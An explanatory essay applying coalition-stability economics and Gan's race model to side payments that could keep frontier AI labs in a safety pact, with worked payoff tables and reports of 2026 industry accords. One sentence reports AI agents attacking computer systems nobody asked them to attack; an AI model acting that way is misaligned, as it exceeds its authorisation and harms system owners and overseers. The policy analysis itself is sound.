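# Side payments that could keep AI developers in a safety pact

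## Why a pact to restrain AI development can lose its members

A safety pact among AI developers is an agreement to limit the speed of capability research, which makes AI models more powerful, or to meet common safety standards. No outside authority enforces it. The candidates are the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. Each lab may prefer a general slowdown to a race, but it may do better still if only its rivals slow down.

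Economists found the same problem in cartels and later in environmental treaties. One remedy they studied is the side payment, or transfer, which is anything of value that one party gives another to get it to join or stay. AI developers could offer each other cash, a share of future profits, computing power or access to a model.

### What the developers have agreed so far

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, came first. It argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. Elon Musk of xAI (by then renamed SpaceXAI) endorsed the essay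 an hour later, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed in the evening, adding that the details still needed work.

The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee so that they could check whether it kept its commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. The second step would be the safety pact, and Amodei warned that some useful forms of it are legally difficult and need government support. But according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement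 on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI could act on safety without new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law is now at issue in a lawsuit over the slowdown.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed seventeen days later on 29 September 2026, carries the names of President Trump and six company leaders. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, where he is president. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

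The account of the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company is to set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
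- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they accepted that law might one day require the same measures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it, does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and transfers nothing of value between signatories. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the matter as settled, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

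Amodei (2026) then called for legislation on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes five principles for it: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and a general pacing of the frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily, but Amodei still rejects a complete pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so on this view an agreement among American companies cannot reduce the risk that far by itself.

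Neither the five principles nor the three steps of the September essay include payments between developers. The November plan does involve money, in the form of legal liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. Damages would go to the people harmed, not to a rival that had lost business by holding back.

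### Who gains from restraint and who pays for it

Sacks answered the September calls by challenging labs that believed in a slower pace to adopt one without waiting for the government. Any lab could do so, but one that slows down alone shares the benefit with every competitor and bears most of the burden itself.

A pact's benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe, which can't be limited to the labs that slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this with three competing labs, each choosing what share of its computing power goes to capability research. A catastrophe that starts at any one of them destroys the stakes of all three, but each lab considers only its own stake, so it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Likewise, when a lab slows down, two thirds of the added safety goes to its rivals, whether or not they slow down too.

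A lab that slows down alone bears the commercial cost itself. In Gan's model, the labs also compete for the commercial reward of leading the market, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. If all three slow down equally, their odds don't change, but if only one does, its odds fall and the others' rise. The sums at stake are large. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for its mission.

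Gan quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule, meaning one limit on capability research that binds every developer. Racing labs take 18 months to get from a model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Without a speed limit, forcing every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of the baseline 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent. Gan therefore concludes that the Accord's audits can reduce risk, but that it will not slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

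These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at an assumed speed. Delay helps in the model because safety research accumulates and makes every later system less dangerous. If the research did not accumulate, a slower pace would only lengthen the time that people live with dangerous systems.

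Restraint can benefit a company, up to a point. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which good practices attract staff. Recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice told the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees that this happens but argues that a company which leads in order to set an example also speeds up the race it wants to restrain. The effect probably works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, such as giving an outside evaluator a desk in the office. It is harder to persuade companies to delay their next model, because they would lose customers to whoever launches first.

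Companies that never joined matter as much as companies that leave. Amodei accepts that American labs can slow down only by as much as they lead their Chinese competitors. If they slow down more than that, the competitors pull ahead, and the pact's members have given up their lead without slowing AI development worldwide.

### Coalitions and their stability

In economic theory, a coalition is a group of parties, such as the members of a safety pact, that act together under an agreement while everyone outside acts alone. A spillover, or externality, is the effect of the coalition's actions on outsiders, or of outsiders' actions on its members. For example, a safety pact lowers the risk to a lab outside it, and that lab creates danger for the members.

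The standard test of whether a coalition lasts comes from research on cartels. Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors (1983), in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*, studied a group of firms that hold back output to keep the price up. Firms outside the group sell at the same high price without holding back, so at any given cartel size they earn more than members do. But a member deciding whether to leave has to consider what it would earn after its departure had made the cartel smaller and the price lower. A coalition has internal stability if no member gains by leaving, and external stability if no outsider gains by joining. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, and Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied this reasoning to environmental treaties, where a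 country outside enjoys the cleaner air that members pay for.

To illustrate the conditions, suppose that each of three developers can hold back or race. A developer that holds back loses business worth 4 but lowers the risk, which gives each of the three, itself included, a benefit worth 3.

| Who holds back | Payoff to each developer that holds back | Payoff to each developer that races |
|---|---|---|
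| All three | 9 − 4 = 5 | – |
| Two | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |
| One | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 |
| None | – | 0 |

A pact of all three developers gives each member 5, but a member that leaves while the others carry on gets 6, so the pact lacks internal stability. The remaining pair lacks it too, because each member gets 2 and would get 3 by leaving. The pair has external stability, however, because the developer outside gets 6 and would get only 5 if it rejoined. The pact therefore unravels until everybody races and gets 0, even though all three could have had 5 each. This result depends on the assumption that the others carry on when one member leaves. If one departure ended all restraint, each member would be choosing between 5 and 0, and none would leave. The example also assumes that a developer loses the same amount by holding back however many rivals do so, whereas in a real market the loss would depend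 on that number.

Models of this kind often predict that only small pacts are stable without side payments. In Barrett's treaty model, a large pact can hold together mainly when cooperation adds little to what the countries would have done alone.

### Three jobs for a payment

A side payment can compensate a member for its costs. If one developer in the example thinks the danger is slight and values each developer's restraint at 1 instead of 3, it gets 3 − 4 = −1 in the full pact. That is worse than no pact, so it will refuse to sign. A payment of slightly more than 1 from the others would cover the loss.

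That sum will not keep the developer in the pact. If it left and the other two continued to hold back, it would get 2, so staying is only as good as leaving if it receives a payment of 3 that stops when it leaves. The purpose of this payment is to reduce what the member would gain by leaving. That gain depends on the others continuing to hold back, whereas compensation is measured against the member's position with no pact. Money handed over in full at signing can therefore compensate a member but do nothing to keep it in, since it has the money either way. Another way to reduce the gain from leaving is to make the prize smaller. If the winner of the race must share its profits with the losers, a developer that leaves the pact to win gains less, provided it must still share after leaving.

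A pact can also penalise members for leaving. If each of the three identical developers lodges a deposit of 2, which it forfeits if it breaks the pact, leaving yields 4 instead of 6. Staying still yields 5, so all three stay. They get their deposits back if nobody leaves, and lose only the use of the money in the meantime. Rewards for staying cost more because somebody has to fund them, and three identical members cannot each receive 1 from the other two. Economists call a pact potentially internally stable if it yields enough to give every member what it could get by leaving. A penalty requires someone to hold the deposits and someone with the standing to decide whether a member has broken the pact. A profit-sharing rule avoids disputes over that decision if it applies to any winner, honest or not, but it still needs a way to make the winner pay.

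## What a developer gains by leaving

A member's leaving payoff is the most it can get on its own, given how the remaining members respond. The leaver controls only its own speed, and it still shares the others' danger and competes with them for the market. In the earlier example of three developers, whether the pact needed any side payments depended on how a leaver expected the other two to respond.

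### How the remaining members might respond

When one of three developers leaves the pact, the other two can keep to the old terms. They can also stay together and re-optimise, choosing the limit that now suits the two of them best. Or they can dissolve the pact, after which all three race.

Most economists who study environmental treaties assume that when a country leaves, the remaining members reset their emissions to whatever is best for the smaller group. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which members set their emissions jointly to do as well as they can as a group, and each country outside does the best it can alone. Without further incentives, only two or three countries typically sign, and never more than four under the mathematical assumptions that economists use most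 often.

The answer is much more hopeful if the pact dissolves when members leave. Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, looked for a worldwide treaty that no country or group of countries could improve on by splitting off. Economists call the set of such arrangements the core. What a group can get by itself depends on what the remaining countries do. Chander and Tulkens assumed that those countries would stop cooperating and each look after itself, and they proved that a suitable treaty then exists. This version is now called the gamma-core. In the formal definition in *The w-value* (2025), each country outside the group makes its best individual response to what the group does, so none sets out to punish the leavers, for instance by polluting more than suits it.

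Barrett, whose treaty model predicts small coalitions, objected that the threat to dissolve a treaty when a member leaves is not credible. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, reply that tolerating a departure can be irrational. They accept that the remaining members may reasonably let a minor country go. But if a country has a lot of pollution to cut or pays a large part of the costs, its departure does so much damage that the others do better to threaten to dissolve the treaty, and the threat keeps it in. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the economists Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis argued that a country should work out who else would leave or join after its departure, rather than expect the treaty to stay intact or collapse completely.

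### Gan's model of the race

Gan's model of three competing labs makes it possible to calculate a leaving payoff for AI developers. Each lab chooses a research share, the percentage *x* of its computing power that goes to capability research, and keeps to it throughout. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The research share determines *T*, the number of months from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science. At a share of 50 percent, *T* is 18 months. For other shares, Gan's formula reduces to

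2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*).

A lab that halves its research share to 25 percent postpones arrival only to month 22, because a slower lab reaches each later stage with more computing power. The lab has to cut its share to 0.06 percent, close to a complete pause, to postpone arrival to month 69.

The share also determines how much danger the lab creates. Some of the danger comes from using a capable model and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both kinds. A year of it at the normal rate lowers the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan adds up each lab's danger over the whole period and averages the three totals to get the industry's cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*H*). When all three labs put half their computing power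 into research, *H* is 1.39 and that chance is 25 percent.

The prize, Π, is the commercial reward for leading the market, and a lab wins it with probability *p*. The contest sensitivity measures how strongly arriving early improves a lab's odds. Gan sets it at 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of both its rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

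These parts combine into the payoff that each lab tries to maximise:

payoff = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*).

The first factor is the probability of survival. The second discounts the payoff to account for the wait, at a rate *r* of 0.25 percent a month. The term in brackets is the value the lab can expect to hold at the end, which is the prize times its probability of winning, plus a base value *B* that it keeps either way. Gan sets the prize at 3*B*, half of the three labs' combined value of 6*B*.

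In this calibration a racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Discounting accounts for 0.0025 of that hurdle. Another 0.005 arises because the lab ignores the two thirds of the danger that fall on its rivals. The contest accounts for the remaining 0.075, which is why sharing the prize is an obvious candidate for a side payment. A common rule moves all three labs together and leaves their odds unchanged, so it accepts any month of delay that lowers hazard by more than 0.0025. The result is a research share of 0.06 percent and, over the 69 months, a 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe, against 75 percent in the race. (The 4.1 percent mentioned earlier applies to a common rule under which every lab also spends a quarter of its computing power on safety.)

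If only one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their research shares from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Gan puts this drop at 27 percent of the reduction from a common rule. Under Gan's payoff formula, the lab that held back gets about 0.38*B* instead of the 0.48*B* it would get in the race, while each rival's payoff rises from 0.48*B* to about 1.01*B*.

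The inputs come from a scenario and are not estimates about real companies. Gan takes them, along with the number of labs, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers its figures "for the sake of example".

Gan also runs a case in which full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule then sets a research share of 0.72 percent and lowers the chance to 3.8 percent. Racing is still much more dangerous than coordination, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The calibration fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the neglected danger to rivals alone push labs past a 50 percent share.

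### Staying and leaving in numbers

Gan does not report what a lab would get by leaving a pact, so the payoffs below were calculated by putting the shares, dates and risks from Gan's tables into the payoff formula.

If all three labs keep to the common rule, each has a one-third chance of the prize, and the bracket in the formula equals 2*B*. The probability of survival is 0.942, and waiting 69 months multiplies the value by 0.842, which leaves each lab with about 1.59*B*. If all three race, the bracket is still 2*B* and waiting multiplies the value by 0.956, but the probability of survival is only 0.25, so each lab gets about 0.48*B*.

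Suppose one lab leaves and raises its research share to 7.7 percent while the other two keep to the rule. The leaver arrives 39 months before them, in month 30. Its odds against each rival are 18.6 to 1, so it wins the prize 90 percent of the time and the bracket rises to 3.71*B*. The leaver makes the world more dangerous, but the two slow labs hold the average down, so cumulative hazard comes to 0.25 and survival to 0.78. After discounting, the leaver gets about 2.68*B*, which is over *B* more than it would get by staying. The other two labs drop from 1.59*B* to 0.75*B* each.

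That is a minimum, since the leaver would do slightly better with a share of 5 percent than with 7.7 percent, getting about 2.72*B*. Racing at full speed would bring it only 2.24*B*, because two rivals that have almost stopped are easy to beat, and beyond a certain point going faster increases the danger more than the chance of winning.

If the remaining pair chooses its best research share again, the shares settle where neither the pair nor the leaver wants to change. Gan's tables give the risk at about a dozen research shares, enough to find that point by interpolation. At that point, the leaver puts about 24 percent of its computing power into research and the pair about 3.4 percent each. The leaver arrives 14 months ahead and wins 58 percent of the time, but the chance of catastrophe is now 47 percent.

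| Response of the other two labs | Leaver's research share | Others' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Leaver's payoff | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep to the old terms | 7.7% | 0.06% | 22% | 2.68*B* | 0.75*B* |
| They re-optimise as a pair | about 24% | about 3.4% | 47% | 1.38*B* | 0.79*B* |
| They dissolve the pact and all race | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.48*B* | 0.48*B* |

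A developer gets 1.59*B* by staying, so leaving is very profitable if the others carry on as before and ruinous if they all race. In the middle case, staying is also better, by about 0.2*B*. The other two developers can deter leaving without racing, because leaving stops being worthwhile once the leaver expects them to raise their research shares from 0.06 to about 2 percent. Two developers wouldn't gain by dropping the third either, since each would then get 0.79*B*.

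The result for the middle case depends on how dangerous the race is. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, staying is worth about 1.71*B* and leaving about 1.87*B* if the others keep to the old terms. If all race, each gets 1.43*B*. If the others re-optimise, staying and leaving are both worth roughly 1.7*B*, too close for interpolation to show which is higher. Lower risk reduces the gain from leaving, because a head start is worth less in Gan's refitted contest, but it also makes the others' response less of a deterrent.

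Labs gain less by leaving a looser pact. Gan calculates the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. It sets every lab's research share at 7.7 percent, leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe and, by the payoff formula, gives each lab about 0.98*B*. A lab that leaves for a 25 percent share gets about 1.05*B* even if the others don't react. That is a gain of 0.07*B*, compared with a gain of 1.09*B* from leaving the strict pact. In Gan's calibration the looser pact is therefore much easier to hold together, but its members give up most of the safety they could have had. Barrett described the same trade-off for treaties, between a broad agreement that requires little and a narrow one that requires a lot. Chander and Tulkens doubt that his model of identical countries settles which is better.

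### Which response is likely among AI companies

Keeping to the old terms for years after a rival has left would be hard to justify to shareholders. If the leaver settles at 7.7 percent, each of the other two gets 0.75*B* by keeping its share unchanged. Either could get about 1.3*B* by raising its share to 3 percent alone, and if both did so, each would get about 1.0*B*. Every frontier lab is also important in Chander and Tulkens's sense, because there are only a few of them and they are close together. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leaver that close to its rivals could soon be winning their customers.

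The companies have said in advance that they may respond to each other. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on published safety frameworks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models. The brief notes that, in practice, a company may weaken its own protections if a rival releases a similar model with fewer. Before OpenAI did so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, according to *openai says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report on its framework. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". These policies cover safeguards on particular models, not the pace of research, but they follow a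 pattern of re-optimisation, in which a company loosens its safeguards somewhat when a rival does, without abandoning restraint.

Some restraint would probably survive a departure because it never depended on a pact. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without a promise from any other company, and Amodei argues that good practice at one company leads others to adopt it. Six weeks is a large concession when the leaders are months apart, but it is far shorter than the 39-month head start that the two loyal labs concede in the calculation above. The delay is therefore weak evidence that companies would keep to strict terms after a rival had left.

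Barrett's objection to the dissolution threat also applies to AI companies. Once one lab has left, the remaining two get 0.79*B* each by staying together and 0.48*B* each by racing, so carrying out a threat to race would leave them much worse off. But they could still end up racing without intending to, because somebody would have to propose new terms, and two companies that have just lost a partner might not trust each other enough to agree on any. In Gan's model, labs race when each does what is best for itself.

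The others will therefore most likely re-optimise, but only after a delay. Until they notice the departure, they keep following the old terms and the leaver collects the higher payoff. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a delay with two firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. The longer the lag before release, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain restraint.

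A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), examines how much time the others have to respond, using a model of a pause between two countries. The trailing country starts six months behind and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That source runs out as the gap closes, so the trailing country needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later can move faster. After two years, the catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.7. With less time to respond, the countries need more monitoring to deter a secret advance, and in Gan's main example the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to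 month 32.

Frontier labs resemble the evenly matched countries in that model more than the lopsided ones. At Gan's growth rate, a lab two years into a pact has 16 times the computing power it started with, and it can switch that power to research whenever it likes. So the payoff from leaving is likely to rise as a pact ages, even if the terms never change. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside every company would help contain that payoff, because the other labs would find out sooner and the leaver would have less time to profit from their good faith.

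### What fixed research shares leave out

In Gan's model, a lab chooses one research share and keeps it until the end. The calculation above can therefore compare what happens if the other labs never respond with what happens if they respond from the start. It cannot represent the realistic sequence in which a lab leaves, the others notice after some months and everyone adjusts. It also excludes a lab that sprints for a year and then offers to rejoin.

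In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is past a safety threshold that rises steadily. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium in which each firm considers just the current positions is a permanent race. If the danger is high, the firms pace themselves instead. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Under pacing, a firm that falls behind races until it has caught up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the threshold and then waits. A firm that jumps ahead therefore gains only a temporary lead, whereas in Gan's model it would keep its advantage to the end. The prospect of a future race can also keep both firms slow today, which makes the threat to dissolve the pact stronger than in a model where labs choose only once. But the model doesn't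 cover what a remaining coalition would do, because with only two firms, the pact ends when one leaves.

Gan's payoff also omits the revenue that labs earn along the way, although under the common rule they would devote about 95 percent of their computing power to customers for almost six years. Including that revenue would make staying more attractive, but a lab that left and built a better model would take some of the same customers, so the net effect is unclear. In both models, a company loses only its own future profits in a catastrophe. Executives who also care about their own lives, their families or other people would find racing less attractive, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that count such losses are easier to keep to a safe pace.

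The three labs are also identical, so each would get the same payoff from leaving. Real developers differ in computing power, how far along they are and how dangerous they think the technology is. A lab that is slightly ahead and doubts the danger could gain by leaving when its two rivals would not, and an equal split of the benefits would then not keep it in the pact.

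## When a pact can afford to keep every member

An unequal split of the payoffs might keep in a lab that would otherwise gain by leaving, if the other members can spare enough to pay it. Suppose a pact among three labs, A, B and C, gives them payoffs of 30, 40 and 50 before any payments. If just one lab left, it would get 42 if it were A, 33 if it were B and 35 if it were C. B and C would lose by leaving because the remaining labs would speed up in response, but A is far enough ahead to gain anyway.

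| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the pact before payments | 30 | 40 | 50 | 120 |
| Payoff from leaving | 42 | 33 | 35 | 110 |
| Payment received (+) or made (−) | +15⅓ | −3⅔ | −11⅔ | 0 |
| Payoff in the pact after payments | 45⅓ | 36⅓ | 38⅓ | 120 |

Without payments, A leaves because it would be 12 better off outside. B can pay up to 7 and C up to 15 before they would rather leave, so together they can pay A the 12 it needs and still have 10 to spare. The table splits that 10 equally among the three labs, though many other divisions would also keep everyone in. A needs a total of at least 42 to stay, and B and C can pay enough to raise its total to as much as 52.

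### The test and its proof

Write *W*(*S*) for the total payoff of a pact *S* and *Lᵢ* for what member *i* would get by leaving it. A division of *W*(*S*) that keeps every member in exists exactly when

*W*(*S*) ≥ sum of *Lᵢ* over all members.

To prove this, first suppose that some division keeps every member in. Each member then gets at least *Lᵢ*, and they have only *W*(*S*) to share, so *W*(*S*) must be at least the sum of the *Lᵢ*. Conversely, suppose that *W*(*S*) is at least that sum. Each member can then receive its *Lᵢ* plus a nonnegative fraction of the surplus, *W*(*S*) minus the sum, with the fractions adding up to one. This division uses up *W*(*S*) exactly, and nobody gets less than it would by leaving.

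The second half of the proof also shows how to set the payments. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) named this method in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, first circulated in October 2004. The scheme is only "almost" ideal because no sharing rule can hold together a pact that fails the test, and a pact of all the parties often fails it. Weikard (2005), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, developed the same idea for cartels whose members differ, and showed that the rule stabilises every cartel that any other rule could. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus applied the idea to climate treaties in 2006.

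As long as each member gets its leaving payoff, how the members split the surplus does not affect whether the pact holds. A, B and C could give the spare 10 to the smallest lab or to the most careful one, and the pact would hold either way. If spillovers to outsiders are positive, each lab also does at least as well as it would with no pact. A lab that leaves still benefits from the restraint of those that stay, so its leaving payoff is no lower than its payoff from an all-out race.

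The result holds only if a unit of value is worth as much to the lab that receives it as to the lab that gives it up, and a lab that leaves loses its payment. The members also need to know one another's leaving payoffs, and A has a reason to exaggerate its own, since the others could afford to give it as much as 52.

The test also covers only members that leave one at a time. After the payments in the table, B and C have a combined 74⅔. If they could get 80 by leaving together, they would, although neither would leave alone. Chander and Tulkens's core, described earlier, is a stricter standard because it also rules out departures by groups.

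### Why familiar ways of splitting the gains fail

The obvious alternative, sharing the gains equally, can lose a member even when the pact yields enough to keep it. Suppose each of the three labs would get 20 if they all raced. The pact's total of 120 is 60 more than their combined total from racing, so an equal split of the gain gives each lab 20 + 20 = 40. A can get 42 by leaving, so it leaves.

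This equal split is the simplest version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal. The rule starts from what each party would have without a deal. That is reasonable for two parties, because if either leaves, there is no deal left. In a pact of three, A compares its share with what it could get if it left while B and C still had an agreement.

Another well-known rule, the Shapley value, pays each member the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. Eyckmans and Finus show how this can go wrong in an example with four players. Three of them, *a*, *b* and *c*, earn 9 together in a coalition, and could get 3⅓, 2⅓ and 1 respectively by leaving. These outside payoffs total 6⅔, so the coalition passes the test easily. But *a*, which has the highest outside payoff, adds the least to the coalition.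 The Shapley value gives it 2⅓ and the other two 3⅓ each, so *a* leaves.

In the same example, a coalition of all four would earn 17⅔, but its members' claims total 18⅔, so no sharing rule can keep all four in. The almost ideal scheme stabilises a coalition of *a*, *b* and *c*, which gives the four players a total of 13⅓, about 75 percent of what full cooperation would yield. The best of the conventional rules that Eyckmans and Finus tried stabilised a coalition of only two, which gives a total of 8, or 45 percent.

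*Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* (Colmer, 2011) compares the rules in a model of five countries that differ in how much they gain from cleaner air and how much it costs them to cut pollution. It also includes Chander and Tulkens's rule, which divides the gains from having a treaty in proportion to how much each country suffers from extra pollution.

| Rule for dividing the treaty's total | Members of the best treaty that holds | Share of the possible gain achieved |
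|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | No treaty holds | 0% |
| Nash bargaining, equal weights | 3 | 30% |
| Chander and Tulkens | 3 | 49% |
| Leaving payoff plus a share of the surplus | 4 | 76% |

Colmer searched through randomly drawn costs and benefits for a case in which the conventional rules failed, so these percentages do not show how often they fail. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Chander and Tulkens, who designed their rule for a treaty that dissolves when a member leaves, so that the leaver falls back to having no treaty. Colmer's test assumes that the remaining countries carry on together. The choice of rule therefore depends on how members expect the others to respond to a departure. The remaining AI labs would probably re-optimise if one left, so payments based on the no-pact position would be the wrong size for them.

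### Whether outsiders would join

A stable pact also needs external stability, meaning that no outsider gains by joining. The sharing scheme is designed only to stop members from leaving, but it also makes one pact externally stable. Of all the pacts that pass the test, this is the one with the highest total welfare, counting both members and outsiders.

Suppose an outsider, D, would gain by joining this pact. As a member, D would receive its leaving payoff plus a share of the surplus. Leaving would return D to its present position, so its leaving payoff equals its present payoff. D therefore gains only if the enlarged pact has a surplus, in which case the enlarged pact also passes the test. If total welfare also rises when D joins, the original pact was not the best one that passes, which contradicts the starting assumption. So no outsider can gain by joining if its joining would raise total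 welfare.

Eyckmans and Finus state this result for every situation with positive spillovers. But they assume in their proof that the members and the newcomer will earn more together than they did apart, which positive spillovers do not guarantee. In one counterexample, three developers each get 0 on their own. The first two can form a pact that earns 10 and gives the third a benefit of 1. Any other pair would earn 1 and also give the developer left out 1. A pact of all three is so cumbersome that it earns only 5. Each of its members could get 1 by leaving, so keeping all three takes 3 and leaves a surplus of 2. The third developer will join to get a share of that surplus, and total welfare will fall from 11 to 5.

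The result therefore also assumes that total welfare rises whenever a pact takes in a member. According to Eyckmans and Finus, this holds in all the applications with positive spillovers that they reviewed, including cartels, joint research and pollution treaties. It also holds for the three labs in Gan's model. By the payoffs calculated earlier, the labs get about 4.75*B* in total if all three follow the common rule, and about 2.96*B* if two keep a pact while the third stays out. Where the assumption fails, members can still protect their pact by turning applicants away.

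The scheme always leads to at least one stable arrangement, though it may be disappointing. Suppose there is no pact at first, and outsiders join one at a time as long as somebody gains by joining. Every pact along the way passes the test for keeping its members, and the process must stop once everyone has joined, if not sooner. It could stop before anyone joins, but if two parties do at least as well together as apart, at least one pact of two or more is stable.

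Keeping every member is much easier when a pact harms outsiders. Weikard shows that with such negative spillovers, the only stable cartel is one that includes all the players, if they use the optimal rule. Eyckmans and Finus explain that research partnerships can help or harm outsiders. If outsiders can easily copy the partners' discoveries, they benefit without joining, but if the partners keep the discoveries to themselves, outsiders fall behind and want to join. A pact that only slows its members down helps everyone outside it. It would be easier to hold together if it also gave members something useful that outsiders couldn't copy.

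### Why payments need members that differ

Payments cannot help if the members are all alike. When *n* identical members share a total of *W*(*S*), each gets *W*(*S*)/*n*, and each could get *L* by leaving. The pact passes the test if *W*(*S*) is at least *nL*, but then each member already gets at least *L* and needs no payment to stay. If the pact fails, every member would get more by leaving, and any payment to one must come from another with just as much reason to leave.

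Colmer's model shows how quickly this limits a treaty. Each country chooses how much pollution to cut. It gains *b* for every unit that any country cuts, and pays *cq*²/2 to cut *q* units itself. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and choose again if one leaves. With seven identical countries and *b* = *c* = 1, each member of a treaty of *s* countries gets *s*²/2 + 7 − *s*, while a country that leaves gets (*s* − 1)² + 7.5 − *s*.

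| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 36.5 |

The payoffs from staying and from leaving both grow as the treaty gains members, but once it has more than three, leaving gives a member the higher payoff. The largest treaty that holds therefore has three members, and it achieves 24 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

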